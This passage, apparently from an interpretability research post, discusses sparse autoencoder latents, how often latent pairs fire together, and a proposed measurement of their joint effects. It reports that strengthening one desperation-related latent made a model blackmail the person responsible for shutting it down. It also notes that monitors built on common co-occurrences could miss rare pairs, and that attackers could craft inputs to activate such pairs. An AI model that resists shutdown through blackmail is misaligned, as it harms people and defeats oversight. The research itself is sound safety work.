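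No study cited here has found such a pair, but Anthropic's researchers describe a single latent with a similarly serious effect. They tested several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses. Strengthening one latent made it blackmail, while strengthening the others did not, although one of them had very similar top examples. The downstream links of the latent that caused blackmail, ranked by TWERA, had pointed to acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Because the researchers strengthened this latent artificially, the result doesn't show how often it would cause blackmail by itself.

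Pairs that never fire together on ordinary text may still affect the model's output. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that accidental weights between features contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An attacker could look for text that activates a combination that never occurred in training, and statistics from ordinary text would not reveal the risk. They think researchers can quite likely ignore accidental weights when studying a model's alignment, but they are not fully convinced. If those weights do matter, how often pairs fire together is the wrong basis for choosing which ones to examine.

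### The measurement that would decide it

Finding out which co-occurrences affect the model's output requires measuring joint effects across the full range of co-occurrence frequencies. A researcher could count how often pairs of latents in one layer fire together over a billion tokens, then sort the pairs into six frequency bands, from more than one joint firing per 100 tokens down to between one per million and one per 10 million. The researcher would draw 1,000 random pairs from each band and, for each pair, 100 tokens on which both latents fire. Each token requires four runs of the model: intact, without the first latent, without the second, and without both. The total is at most 2.4 million runs, which is practical for a small model.

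Each band's contribution to the total effect is the average size of its joint effect multiplied by its number of joint firings. Uneven frequencies concentrate the effect if the frequent bands contribute most of the total, but not if the bands contribute equally or the rare ones contribute most. The average should use absolute values so that a pair's positive and negative effects on different tokens don't cancel. Repeating the measurement with a second SAE would show whether the result depends on how the first SAE divided up the model's features.

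Randomly sampled pairs of latents would almost never include the ones responsible for consequential behaviour. The researcher would instead start from tokens where the model does something serious, such as complying with a request it usually refuses, and measure the joint effect of every active pair on that behaviour. With 64 active latents, this takes 2,081 runs per token: one intact, 64 with a single latent removed and 2,016 with a pair removed. The researcher would then check how often the pairs with the largest effects fire together in ordinary text. Monitoring a small set of frequent co-occurrences could be useful for safety if these pairs are mostly common, but it would miss them if they are mostly rare or absent, even if it predicted average loss well.
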